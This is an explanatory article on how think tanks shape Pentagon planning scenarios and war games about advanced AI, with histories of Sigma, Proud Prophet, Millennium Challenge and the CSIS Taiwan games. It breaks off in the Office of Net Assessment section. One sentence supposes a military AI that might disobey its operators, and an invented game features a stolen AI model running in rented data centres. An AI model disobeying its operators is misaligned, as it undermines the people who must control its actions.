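# How US think tanks influence Pentagon scenario planning and war games about advanced AI

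## What are planning scenarios, war games and think tanks in American defence?

A planning scenario describes a possible future situation against which a government tests its forces, budgets or policies. A war game is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a made-up conflict or crisis and face the consequences. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses both to prepare for possible future wars. Some of the scenarios and games come from think tanks, organisations outside government that research public policy and try to inform it. In recent years several think tanks have turned to advanced artificial intelligence, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks. They write scenarios about AGI's arrival and invite officials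 to play through the crises that might follow.

Whether any of this changes what the Pentagon does depends a good deal on which office takes it up, because several offices share the planning and each produces something different.

### The offices that plan

The Secretary of Defense's policy staff, formally the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, writes guidance that the rest of the department works from. The U.S. Code makes the Under Secretary responsible for the Defense Planning Guidance, which steers the armed services' budget requests, and for guidance on the contingency plans that military commanders prepare. According to the Department of War's *Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy, Plans and Forces*, one branch of the policy staff drafts the National Defense Strategy and reviews the commanders' plans. A smaller office inside that branch advises on planning scenarios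 and makes sure that leaders understand technological trends, according to its mission statement, the Department of War's *Deputy Assistant Secretary of War for Strategy and Force Development*. Given those duties, an outside scenario about AGI should, at least formally, go to this office.

The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE) assesses whether a weapon or a force is worth its price. In a report to Congress, CAPE (2023) traced its origins to an Office of Systems Analysis dating from 1961 and described itself as the only independent adviser to the Secretary that analyses the cost-effectiveness of programmes and plans across the department.

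The Joint Staff works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military adviser. It assesses the plans of the combatant commands and checks whether the services' budget proposals follow the department's priorities. Its own gaming division runs political and military games for senior leaders.

The eleven combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, are the headquarters that write war plans and would direct the fighting. The services (the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force) work out what forces they need and ask for the money.

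### Planning scenarios and contingency plans

During the 1990s each service made its own assumptions about the next war, and its analysis tended to favour the forces it already preferred. This account comes from *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials told the GAO that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, had no objective basis for deciding whether to spend limited money on more Navy ships or more Air Force fighters. In 2002 the department therefore created a shared library of scenarios called Support for Strategic Analysis.

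The design had three layers for each threat. The policy staff wrote a Defense Planning Scenario, which described in broad terms the threat, the strategic approach to it, and the assumptions that analysts should use, including what the adversary could do. The Joint Staff added a concept of operations, which described how American forces would fight and named the major elements, such as ships and fighter squadrons. CAPE then added a "Detailed View" with refined numbers and types of units. The services all started from this material when they studied what forces they needed, and they used those studies to prepare their budgets. The scenarios assumed the forces that the department expected to have at the end of its multi-year budget programme.

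It worked badly. A Detailed View took one to two years to build and approve, and CAPE gave up making new ones in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped producing concepts of operations for the library in 2015 and retired the old ones in March 2018. Officials told GAO that the services had used their role in the drafting to write their favoured forces into the starting point, and had avoided analysis that might put those forces at risk. Michael Fitzsimmons argued similarly in an Army War College monograph that uncertainty and complexity combine with the department's bureaucratic habits to defeat what looks like a simple and sensible idea.

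The department has since repaired part of the system. A memorandum of February 2022, which GAO accepted as meeting its recommendations, made the approved Defense Planning Scenarios part of a common starting point again. Under the memorandum, analysis of a joint campaign should include at least one case built on that starting point, and further cases that depart from it are expected. A think tank with an AGI scenario could therefore try to have it approved or have it used as an extra case in a study. An approved scenario would shape the analysis behind the services' budgets, but the history suggests that approval is slow and that every service will want a say. An extra case is much easier to get, but it doesn't commit anyone to the scenario.

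Unlike a planning scenario, a contingency plan is something a commander can carry out in a crisis. Combatant commanders write these plans ahead of a potential crisis, at one of the four levels of detail that the Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes. The least detailed is a commander's estimate, which may be only a briefing on several possible courses of action. The most detailed is an operations plan, which includes annexes, the specific forces required and a timetable for moving them.

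A planning scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful AI model would help the Pentagon decide whether its cyber forces will be large enough in the 2030s. A contingency plan for the same theft would set out which units would act if it happened, and on whose orders. A call for the Pentagon to "plan for AGI" could mean either kind of planning, and a different office would have to do each.

### What happens in a war game

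Joint military doctrine, as quoted in GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), defines a war game as a representation of conflict or competition in an artificial setting, where players make decisions and then face the results. The main product of a war game is an understanding of how and why people made their choices. A military exercise, in the department's usage, differs from a war game because it moves real troops and equipment. A model is a physical, mathematical or logical representation of a system, and a simulation runs a model over time, usually to produce numbers.

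War games vary widely in size. The *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* lists war-gaming as the fourth of seven steps in the standard planning process. In this step, a staff plays through each possible course of action before comparing them and asking the commander to pick one. A much larger Navy game, which GAO auditors watched in May 2022, had over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations and dealt with supplying a fleet under attack. It was the second in a series of three, and its designers had drawn on two earlier games by the Center for Naval Analyses, a government-funded research centre.

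An invented example shows the parts of a war game. The scenario is set in 2029. An American AI company has told the White House that thieves copied its best model and that copies are running in two rented data centres, one in an allied country and one in a neutral one. The players, six former officials, take the roles of the national security adviser, the secretaries of defense and state, the head of intelligence, the head of US Cyber Command and the company's chief executive. The organisers, or "control team", play everybody else, including China.

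In the first turn, the players have forty minutes to agree on orders. They spend half of it discussing whether anyone in the room can compel the company to hand over the model's technical details. They then ask the ally to switch off its data centre, and they order Cyber Command to break into the other one and disable it. Control adjudicates, which means it decides what happens. It rules that the ally complies after a day. It sets the break-in's odds of success at seven in ten and rolls a ten-sided die. The die comes up four, so the break-in succeeds and the second copy is disabled. Control also rules that a hospital has lost its records, which were held in the same building.

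The second turn opens two days later in game time. The neutral country has accused Washington of an attack, China has offered it help, and the company sees signs of a third copy. After arguing about whether to own up, the players admit the operation, offer to pay for the damage and privately ask China to help find the third copy. Control rules that China agrees to talk but shares nothing, and ends the game.

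Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which describes what the players discussed and what the organisers conclude from it. Their report recommends that the government decide, before any crisis, who can demand technical details from an AI company. Six experienced people got stuck on that question during the game, which gives the recommendation some support. The game is not evidence of how China would behave, because the control team made up China's behaviour.

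This game would become a tabletop exercise if a moderator led the same six people through the same two days as a conversation, without the die and the formal orders. A tabletop exercise is a war game played as a guided discussion, usually in a few hours, without detailed rules or computer models. (Despite the name, it is not an exercise in the military sense, because it moves no forces.) If the people were removed as well, it would be a computer simulation. A programmer would write rules for each side and simulate the theft ten thousand times to see how often a third copy survives. A single game cannot give that frequency, but the programmer has to decide beforehand how the secretary of state reacts to the hospital, which is the kind of question a game is meant to explore.

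In the Pentagon's own games, a sponsor, normally the office with the problem being studied, requests the game and pays for it. The sponsor receives the report and can use it or ignore it. Most of these games are classified, so outsiders rarely see the results.

### The organisations outside

The federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, are the closest to the Department of Defense. An outside body runs each one under a long-term agreement with a government sponsor, to do research that neither the government nor ordinary contractors can do as well. According to GAO, the department sponsored ten as of 2023. A military department or defence organisation manages each of these, so each has a standing customer inside the Pentagon.

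An independent think tank has no such fixed sponsor and relies on some mix of donations, grants and contracts. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, one of the large ones, described itself as a nonprofit with 220 full-time staff that takes no specific policy positions (CSIS, 2016). The Center for a New American Security has its own gaming lab. In *Pentagon Needs to Do Better Job of Tracking Wargames, Report Finds*, Chris Gordon quotes Becca Wasser, who headed the lab, warning against relying on games alone to argue for a weapon or a way of fighting. She pointed out that two participants in the same game can draw different lessons from it.

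University centres, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, do similar work. The Naval War College and the National Defense University also run games, but they are part of the Pentagon. Advocacy groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, start from a position they want the government to adopt. An advocacy group can write a good scenario, but it has probably chosen that scenario with a policy in mind. The same suspicion is reasonable for the other kinds of organisation, since every funder has interests.

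RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has worked for the armed forces since the 1940s, does both research sponsored by the Pentagon and research it initiates itself. It runs FFRDCs, including the Arroyo Center, which the Army sponsors. Under that arrangement, an Army headquarters office paid for a RAND study of how the Pentagon develops and uses scenarios, which also outlined planning scenarios for the 2018 strategy review. For RAND's work on AGI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the centre initiates its own research and pays for it with income from RAND's operations and gifts from philanthropic supporters, who RAND says have no influence over findings or recommendations. The centre also says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers and others. Both kinds of work carry the RAND name, but a report's funding statement usually shows whether anyone in the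 Pentagon asked for it.

### Why people disagree about what AGI is

Defining AGI as "AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks" leaves room for disagreement. "Most" and "all" are far apart, and "people" might mean an average adult or the best specialist in each field. Some definitions require success on tests, while others require the ability to hold down a job. Suppose a system proves theorems and writes software better than nearly anyone, yet loses track of an ordinary office project after a week. Two officials could agree on every fact about the system and still reasonably disagree about whether it is AGI. Some people also have a stake in the answer, because a company gains attention from announcing AGI and a sceptic gains from a definition that no current system meets.

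RAND tries to move past "definitional disagreements" about AGI to the real-world implications. That is sensible for a game, since the organisers can simply state what the AI in their scenario can do. It helps less with a plan. If a plan comes into force "when AGI arrives", somebody has to declare that it has arrived, and a budget office cannot cost a force against a capability that two branches of the department understand differently. A planner would do better with an observable trigger, such as an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack with no human help.

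### Four steps of influence

Think tanks often say that their work informs decision-makers. The claim is vague enough to be true of almost anything, so it helps to break influence into four steps:

1. Someone in government reads the report.
2. An office adopts its scenario, for example as a Defense Planning Scenario or as a case in an official study.
3. Officials play it in a war game or tabletop exercise.
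4. A plan, a budget or a law changes because of it.

Evidence that a think tank's work reached one step does not show that it reached the next. A general who cites a report in a speech has presumably read it, but his command's contingency plans may be unchanged. A list of senior players shows that a think tank has access to them, but not what they did after the game. The steps also do not always come in order. Officials can play a scenario that no office has adopted, and Congress can write a law based on a report that no planner has opened. The fourth step requires the most evidence, because it takes both a document that changed and some reason to think that it would not have changed anyway.

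Such evidence is hard to find even for the Pentagon's own games. Defence officials told GAO that it is difficult to link any one game directly to a specific policy outcome. They said this is partly as it should be, because games belong in a series alongside other kinds of analysis, and no single game should justify a major decision. The department's record-keeping makes a game's influence harder to trace. In 2023 GAO recommended a master calendar of war games and a common way of sharing their data, but it still listed both recommendations as open, with no update from the department as of December 2025. Because most games are also classified, missing evidence does not prove that a think tank's scenario had no effect, but claiming an effect requires more evidence than a list of who attended.

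## Have war games changed American policy before?

Older war games are easier to judge than recent ones because the government has declassified some of the records and the players have had decades to talk about them. Five American cases from the 1960s to 2023 have received enough attention to be worth checking. A series on Vietnam is the best documented of the five and the clearest failure.

### RAND's political games

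In the 1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, two social scientists at RAND, developed a game about foreign policy and called the method political gaming. Earlier war games had mostly been about battles. Goldhamer wrote an internal paper on a possible "Cold War game" in 1954, and the Ford Foundation, a philanthropy, paid for part of the work that followed.

In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) claimed that political games taught the players, let them test a strategy before it was used in the real world, and revealed problems that deserved research. They did not list prediction as a benefit. The claim about testing strategies is the most ambitious, because the opponent in a game is only a group of colleagues trying to think like a foreign government.

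In *Political Gaming*, a lecture at the Army War College, Bloomfield (1959) admitted that "eyebrows are still raised at the notion of grown men playing such games". He added that the military's advanced schools were already trying out a mixture of political and military gaming. Within a few years the Joint Chiefs of Staff had an office for such games, the Joint War Games Agency.

### The Sigma games on Vietnam

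Between 1962 and 1967, the Joint Chiefs of Staff sponsored and organised a series of classified games on Vietnam, called Sigma, through their Joint War Games Agency. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the communist side, and a control team umpired. *The Wargames That Prophesized America’s Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

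Games with different scenarios, rules and players produced nearly the same results. Blue repeatedly tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving up, but North Vietnam kept fighting. After the first game, in 1962, the Red team explained that it had set out to win even if that took years, while Blue seemed to be trying only not to lose. The organisers concluded that American troops, once introduced, would "be there for some time".

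Sigma I-64, played from 6 to 9 April 1964, has the fullest record. Three weeks earlier, the National Security Council had committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. President Lyndon Johnson had told the military to prepare a campaign of gradually increasing pressure on the North, including air strikes, that could begin at 30 days' notice. The game tested roughly that campaign. According to a summary of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* in the Hoover Institution's archive, the game had three teams of about 15 players, two moves and "free" adjudication, in which umpires used their judgement rather than fixed rules.

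Harold Ford, a CIA officer who attended the game, recalled some twenty years later in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that the military players ranged from lieutenant colonels to brigadier generals, and that some of the Blue team believed firmly in victory through airpower. In the game, North Vietnam took heavy damage from the air but kept increasing its pressure on the South. By the end, Blue could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or start to back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, came to critique the game on its last day and furiously accused the organisers of rigging it.

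Two CIA officers who had played made nearly the opposite complaint. In a memo of 16 April 1964, which Ford quotes, they wrote that too many people at the game had assumed bombing would weaken the North's ability to support the war or make its leaders call off the guerrillas. They called both assumptions "highly dubious", because the guerrillas drew most of their strength from inside South Vietnam. They also thought the players had badly underestimated American public opinion. Ford never learned of any reaction to the memo.

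In September the agency repeated the game, this time with senior officials as the players. Smith had proposed mid-September in *SIGMA II-64 Memorandum from W.Y. Smith to Bundy*, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, marked his agreement to take part. The outcome was about as gloomy as in April. But a good part of the government's leadership had made up its mind before the second game. On 7 September a top-level White House meeting had reached a consensus that air attacks on the North were "inevitable", probably from early in the new year.

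The 1965 game was also poorly timed. According to the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report*, it ran from 26 to 30 July, with players no more senior than major general. On 28 July, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000.

#### Who took notice

In 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, asked his superior, Dean Rusk, why the government was considering air action against North Vietnam when Sigma, a recent war game, had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". His question is contemporary evidence that officials near the top used the game as an argument.

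It is less clear whether Ball got his opinion from the game. He had studied the limited results of bombing Germany in the Second World War. Ford, relying on the journalist David Halberstam, also traces much of Ball's material to Robert Johnson, a State Department official whose small interagency group had concluded in March 1964, before Sigma I-64, that bombing would not work. On 5 October, Ball sent Rusk, Bundy and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, a long memorandum setting out his objections. According to the State Department's *370. Editorial Note*, formal discussion of the memorandum began only on 7 November, when it became part of a working group's papers.

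Schneider and Ganz say that John McCone, the director of the CIA, documented, as Ball did, that the games had lowered his confidence in strategic bombing and escalation. But in an April 1965 memo that Ford reproduces, McCone supported the decision to use ground forces and complained that the planned air attacks were too modest to hurt Hanoi. A former assistant told Ford in 1984 that McCone had wanted any bombing to be sudden and large. Watching gradual bombing fail in a game may lead a player to favor heavier bombing.

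McNamara, Bundy and LeMay criticized the games. They said the designers had given too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought the games emphasized human emotion over rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to the President. Ford described the effect of Sigma I-64 on contingency planning as "Apparently none", and he noted that the later air campaign somewhat resembled what Blue had tried.

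Officials in those years also ignored warnings that didn't come from war games. Robert Johnson's report had no effect, and in November 1964 an intelligence panel expressed similar doubts about bombing to a group that went on to recommend it. Ford's later history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, found that the agency's analysts had repeatedly doubted that more military pressure alone could win. The same message had no effect as a game, a staff study or an intelligence estimate, which suggests that officials resisted the message itself and that a better-designed game would not have helped.

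The games' accuracy is also easy to exaggerate. The Hoover Institution credits them with accurately predicting the dates when the bombing would begin and the Marines would land at Da Nang. But the scenario writers worked for the Joint Chiefs, who were planning the bombing, so a roughly correct date isn't especially impressive. The forecast of a long stalemate is much more impressive.

### Proud Prophet

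Proud Prophet, a secret nuclear game held in 1983, has the opposite reputation. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, an economist who had run games at RAND. He had wanted to hold a superpower crisis game during Kennedy's presidency, but McNamara opposed it. In November 1981, Schelling proposed the game to Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of Defense, and to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It would test the existing war plans under the pressure of a crisis, and both officials would take part.

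Weinberger agreed but insisted on hiding his role, because he thought the players would behave differently if they knew, and a leak might alarm Moscow. A new unit at the National Defense University organised the game under Phillip Karber, a defense analyst who reported directly to Weinberger and the chairman. After a year and a half of preparation, play began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for twelve days spread over seven weeks. Several hundred people took part, from every armed service, the military commands, the CIA and the State Department. Karber passed on Weinberger's decisions as if they were his own, a retired Air Force general did the same for the chairman, and Schelling ran the control team. These details, and the course of play, come from *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal.

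The Soviet team opened with a biological attack on Bonn, and NATO took four days to identify the attacker. The Soviets and their allies invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO air bases. When the invading forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviets responded in kind. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Both sides then used larger weapons against ports and bridges, followed by strategic weapons against military targets, which also damaged cities. Finally, Weinberger followed NATO's doctrine to its last stage and ordered an all-out nuclear strike. Half a billion people died in the game, although neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war.

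Most of this story rests on later recollection. The Pentagon has declassified the after-action report, but with heavy redactions, and the findings and their "real world implications" are missing. One surviving remark is that signals one side thinks simple and clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game". For the rest, War Room relies on a 2022 interview with Karber, a book by the game's chronicler, Paul Bracken, and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. Karber and Bracken know more about the game than almost anyone, but both helped to run it and would naturally like it to have mattered.

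According to Bracken, the game led Weinberger and the chairman to immediately throw out many strategic concepts they found irresponsible or out of line with what American forces could do. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before anything lands. He writes that the two men also learned not to expect the Soviets to accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, because in the game the Soviets had responded with massive retaliation.

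The best evidence that the game changed policy would be a change in written guidance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, Weinberger signed guidance in March 1982 that embraced preparing for a long nuclear war, and a presidential directive in May called for the capability to sustain one. A later guidance document that dropped the idea of preparing for a long war and cited the game would be nearly conclusive, but War Room's account doesn't mention one.

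What is known about later policy tends to count against Bracken's claim. NATO kept MC 14/3, the doctrine that Blue had followed to disaster in the game, until 1991. In 2013 the Obama administration was still telling the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack, which is closely related to launch on warning. Weinberger may well have left the game more cautious, and that could have mattered a great deal in a real crisis. But that would be a change in one person's judgement, and the usual claim is that the game changed the war plans.

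### The Day After format

RAND's "Day After" exercises began as a study for the Air Force on what the spread of nuclear weapons would mean for American strategy after the Cold War. In *“The Day After...” Study*, Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) wanted, among other things, to chart the future role of nuclear weapons in US defense strategy and to develop a long-term strategy against proliferation. They addressed their results to defense planners and policy analysts, and called the sessions "policy exercises".

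RAND's collection *New Challenges, New Tools for Defense Decisionmaking* (2003), edited by Stuart Johnson, Martin Libicki and Gregory Treverton, has a chapter on the method. An exercise has three steps:

1. The players go several years into the future, where a crisis has begun. They act as advisers who have to prepare their chief for a high-level meeting, and they discuss what to recommend.
2. The crisis gets worse, for instance because someone has used a nuclear weapon. The players meet again and advise on what to do the day after.
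3. The players come back to the present and go through a draft memorandum on what the government should do now, so that the crisis never happens or does less harm.

In the third and last step of a Day After exercise, the players argue over a list of present-day policies. This is much closer to something an office could use than the bad situation and critique that Sigma's players finished with. But the organisers write the worsening crisis in advance, so the players' advice in the first step does little to change what happens in the second. RAND has since used the same basic format for crises involving AGI.

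#### "The Day After... in Cyberspace"

In the mid-1990s the office of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for command, control, communications and intelligence asked RAND to study attacks on computer networks. RAND ran an exercise several times during 1995 to help build a lasting national consensus on a strategy. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes the players as senior national security officials and representatives of the telecommunications and information systems industries.

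The scenario was a confrontation with Iran in the Persian Gulf around the year 2000. As the crisis grew, computers and networks failed in the United States and allied countries, and the players could not easily tell an attack from an accident or identify who was behind it. They also struggled to work out who in Washington was supposed to be in charge, since the telephone network and the banks were privately owned. One of the main recommendations in RAND's 1996 report was that the government name a single focal point to lead the federal response.

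The government later took steps similar to those RAND had recommended. In July 1996 President Clinton set up a commission on protecting critical infrastructure, and in May 1998 he signed a directive, PDD-63, that created a national coordinator for the subject. The government would probably have acted without RAND's exercise, because the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995 had already led the administration to review how well the country protected its infrastructure, and that review fed into the commission. The exercise may have made computer attacks a larger part of the government's response, but the documents at hand do not prove it.

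### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge was much larger, costing about $250 million and involving roughly 13,500 people. Congress had required an exercise of this kind, and US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed new ways of fighting, ran it from 24 July to 15 August 2002. Some participants moved real forces while others played in linked computer simulations, so it was both a war game and a military exercise.

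The scenario set the United States against a country in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the Red side. He expected Blue to listen to his electronic communications, so he sent messages by motorcycle. When Blue's fleet approached and demanded his surrender, he struck first with a mass of cruise missiles and small boats and sank sixteen warships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet because the exercise had two more weeks to run and thousands of people were waiting to take part. They then restricted what Red could do. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander in protest and wrote to colleagues that the command had scripted the outcome. *Army Times* reported the story that August.

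Both sides of the dispute are well documented from the time. Van Riper complained during the weeks of the exercise, and commanders answered then that they had to restart the fleet to test the rest of their concepts. The command later conceded in its own report that it had restricted Red's free play to the point where the outcome was scripted. The vivid details of how Red planned its attack depend more on what Van Riper said afterwards.

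The restart was reasonable, but using the second half as evidence that the new concepts worked was a mistake. Joint Forces Command went on promoting one of them, effects-based operations, until a new commander, General James Mattis, told his staff to stop using it in 2008. He did so six years after the game and gave his own reasons, such as the concept's demand for an unattainable level of knowledge about the enemy, so his decision is weak evidence that the game changed policy. Millennium Challenge did become the standard warning about rigged games, and officers who teach "red teaming" (the practice of assigning people to attack one's own plan) still use it. The game affected how the military talks about gaming, but it is much harder to find a war plan that changed because of it.

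### The CSIS games on Taiwan

The most recent case comes from outside government. In January 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published *The First Battle of the Next War*, by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham. The private Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the project, and no Pentagon office had to approve it. The game simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026, and players with backgrounds in government, the military and think tanks played it 24 times.

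The designers played the game 24 times so they could change one assumption at a time, such as whether Japan let American aircraft fight from bases on its territory. In most versions the invasion failed and Taiwan survived as a self-governing island, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and thousands of lives. The United States also ran out of its best long-range anti-ship missiles within about the first week, so the designers recommended buying many more.

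Schneider and Ganz directly compare Sigma with the games by CSIS and the Center for a New American Security. Those games also pointed to a costly war that would be hard to control, and their players also included prominent people, among them members of Congress, former under secretaries and four-star generals. Unlike Sigma, they were in the newspapers, so the White House could hardly have missed them. Yet as of September 2024, Schneider and Ganz wrote, the United States had not increased its munitions inventory, and Taiwan had not significantly changed its defense plans.

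That may be slightly too harsh, because missile stocks rise only years after the Pentagon places orders. In March 2023 the Pentagon asked Congress for multi-year contracts for several missiles, including the anti-ship missile that ran out in the CSIS games. But the request came only two months after the report, and the Pentagon takes much longer than that to prepare a budget. The war in Ukraine had also been using up Western ammunition for a year by then. CSIS gave advocates of larger orders a memorable figure, which probably helped them, but there is no good reason to think the Pentagon would have left the missiles out of its request without the report.

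### Why Sigma failed where Proud Prophet is said to have worked

Both games had senior players, but Weinberger made the decisions in his, so the person who would have advised the president on using nuclear weapons had already ordered their use in the game and seen the result. Johnson did not play in Sigma. His advisers determined what he heard about it, and the most powerful of them thought the games were worthless.

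Weinberger had also asked for his game. He chose to test the plans, gave the organisers direct access to him and shared the results with few people. Sigma was part of the Joint Chiefs' regular programme, which by 1965 was producing three or four senior exercises a year. McNamara had not ordered it, so he could dismiss it without having to justify holding it.

How far the decision had already progressed probably mattered most. In 1964 the government was moving towards bombing and had publicly committed itself to South Vietnam, so accepting Sigma's result meant reversing course in an election year. In June 1983 nobody was about to start a nuclear war, so Weinberger could abandon a bad idea privately and with almost no political damage. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use games in an emergency, because officials are keenest to run a game when a decision is close, and by then they may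 be least willing to learn from it.

The other three cases fit this account only loosely. The cyberspace exercise had a sponsor who wanted an answer and had no settled policy to defend, and it plausibly had some effect. Joint Forces Command also commissioned its own game, but it had a stake in the concepts passing and overrode the unfavorable results. CSIS had no official customer. These five famous games are not a fair sample, and another historian could pick five others.

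Proud Prophet may also look more successful than Sigma partly because less of its record is public. The Sigma archive contains the reports, memos and complaints, so anyone can trace the warning up through the government to where it stopped. For Proud Prophet, the pages that would show what Weinberger's department did next are still redacted, and the claim of success comes from people who worked on the game. If the Sigma records had stayed secret and only Ball had talked, people might now remember Sigma as the game that nearly stopped the Vietnam War.

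## How does the Pentagon commission studies and games from outside?

Caspar Weinberger sponsored a war game as Secretary of Defense, but most sponsors are less senior. A sponsor can use its own staff, ask one of the military's gaming centres, or hire an outside provider, either an FFRDC or an ordinary contractor.

### From a question to a budget

Both inside and outside providers contributed to the Navy's May 2022 game on supplying a fleet under attack. According to GAO, the sponsor was the Deputy Chief of Naval Operations for Fleet Readiness and Logistics, the officer responsible for keeping ships supplied and repaired. The Navy wanted to spread out its forces, and the sponsor needed to know how to supply them in a Pacific war. The Naval War College, which belongs to the Navy, ran the game. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), the Navy's FFRDC, contributed through its two earlier games.

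A sponsor normally commissions work from an outside provider such as CNA through a task order, which is an order for one piece of work under an existing contract. The order specifies the question, the product and the deadline. How the sponsor words the question greatly affects what the provider studies. If the sponsor asks how the fleet could use AI to manage its fuel, the provider is unlikely to study whether the AI might disobey.

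The provider then needs data, which outsiders often struggle to get. Government gamers have easier access to highly sensitive information, and they can order serving officers to take part. Officials told GAO about an FFRDC that could not properly adjudicate players' moves because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities. Contractors complained that sensitive data reached them late and that they could not get information on matters the department had yet to decide. A game about advanced AI would probably be even harder to design, because its designers would need secrets from AI companies as well as from the government.

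Next, the designers write the scenario, choose the players and decide how to adjudicate. The services and commands named ten handbooks and other guides that they follow, and GAO found 13 principles that the guides share. The guides differ on important points, such as who should play the adversary. Some recommend intelligence analysts, while others also recommend operations experts, who may be better at producing a realistic plan. Good adversary players are scarce because the same few experts get invitations to many games.

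The games usually take place in a secure building, and the provider records what the players do and why. Officials said FFRDCs can take a long time to write their reports afterwards, which is a serious drawback if the sponsor has a budget deadline.

The Navy's main finding was that the investments that gave commanders the most flexibility did the most to keep forces supplied, and that many of them were relatively cheap. The Navy said it would use the series to develop its logistics concepts and to decide how to organise and fund its dispersed forces. GAO did not track whether the finding affected a budget.

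The Marine Corps has claimed a more direct connection between war games and spending. In 2020 it announced Force Design 2030, a ten-year plan to shrink or abolish some kinds of unit and reorganise others. It later said it had based its decisions about what to buy and what to give up on exercises, experiments, war games and other analysis. This is the clearest such connection in GAO's review, but it is the Corps' own account and doesn't separate the influence of the games from that of the other evidence.

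Under the February 2022 memorandum that restored the common planning scenarios, analysis should also be transparent, robust and well designed if it supports a decision that goes to the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the Deputy's Management Action Group (a committee of senior leaders). The standard covers war games too. A sponsor would have trouble meeting it with an outside game whose organisers kept no record of how they adjudicated.

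### What an FFRDC may and may not do

The Pentagon relies on FFRDCs partly because their agreements are meant to give them access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not see. The government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, have long set the terms of these agreements. A sponsor may give its FFRDC work without holding a competition. An agreement can run for up to five years, and the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre before renewing it.

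In return, the centre has to work in the public interest, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It also may not bid against them when a federal agency asks for proposals, unless the job is to run an FFRDC. A bidder that had read its rivals' confidential data would have an unfair advantage. But the ban on bidding does not have to cover the rest of the parent organisation. In the yearly defence spending law, Congress also caps the staff time that the department can buy from its centres.

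The three best-known parent organisations of federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) serve different customers. RAND runs separate centres for the Army, for the Air Force, and for the Secretary's office and the joint commands. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) works mainly for the Secretary's office and other defence-wide bodies. CNA works for the Navy and Marine Corps, and about 500 of its roughly 625 employees belong to its FFRDC. RAND also runs AGI exercises outside these arrangements, which it initiates itself and funds partly through donations.

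The agreements are also supposed to protect a centre's independence. An FFRDC can refuse to support a game if the sponsor is compromising its objectivity. Contractors have a more obvious incentive to please the sponsor, who may hire them again. Staff at one combatant command told GAO they came to wonder whether an aerospace company that had run a game for them was using it to promote systems it sold. Government gamers can be biased too. Some work for the office whose ideas they are testing, and officials said they may want to avoid embarrassing it. In principle, the FFRDC is the best placed of the three to stay objective, but it still depends on a few customers.

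An FFRDC agreement gives a centre a lasting relationship with the government, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular office will keep ordering work. In 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing. IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, then told his employees that he had received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for that office, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. GAO (2026) found that the testing office's remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

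The Pentagon does not know how much it pays outsiders for war games. GAO asked 42 defence organisations what they had spent on war games in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, and 35 gave figures. These added up to at least $279 million, but GAO called the total neither comprehensive nor reliable, because the department does not require anyone to budget for games or track their cost. European Command, for example, does not record how much of each contractor's time goes to gaming. The amount cannot be worked out from the total revenues of RAND, IDA and CNA either, since all three do a great deal of other research.

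### The Office of Net Assessment

For fifty years, a small Pentagon office called the Office of Net Assessment commissioned an unusual amount of outside research about the distant future. President Richard Nixon created it in 1973, and Andrew Marshall directed it until January 2015. A net assessment compares American forces with those of an opponent, including how each side is likely to change.

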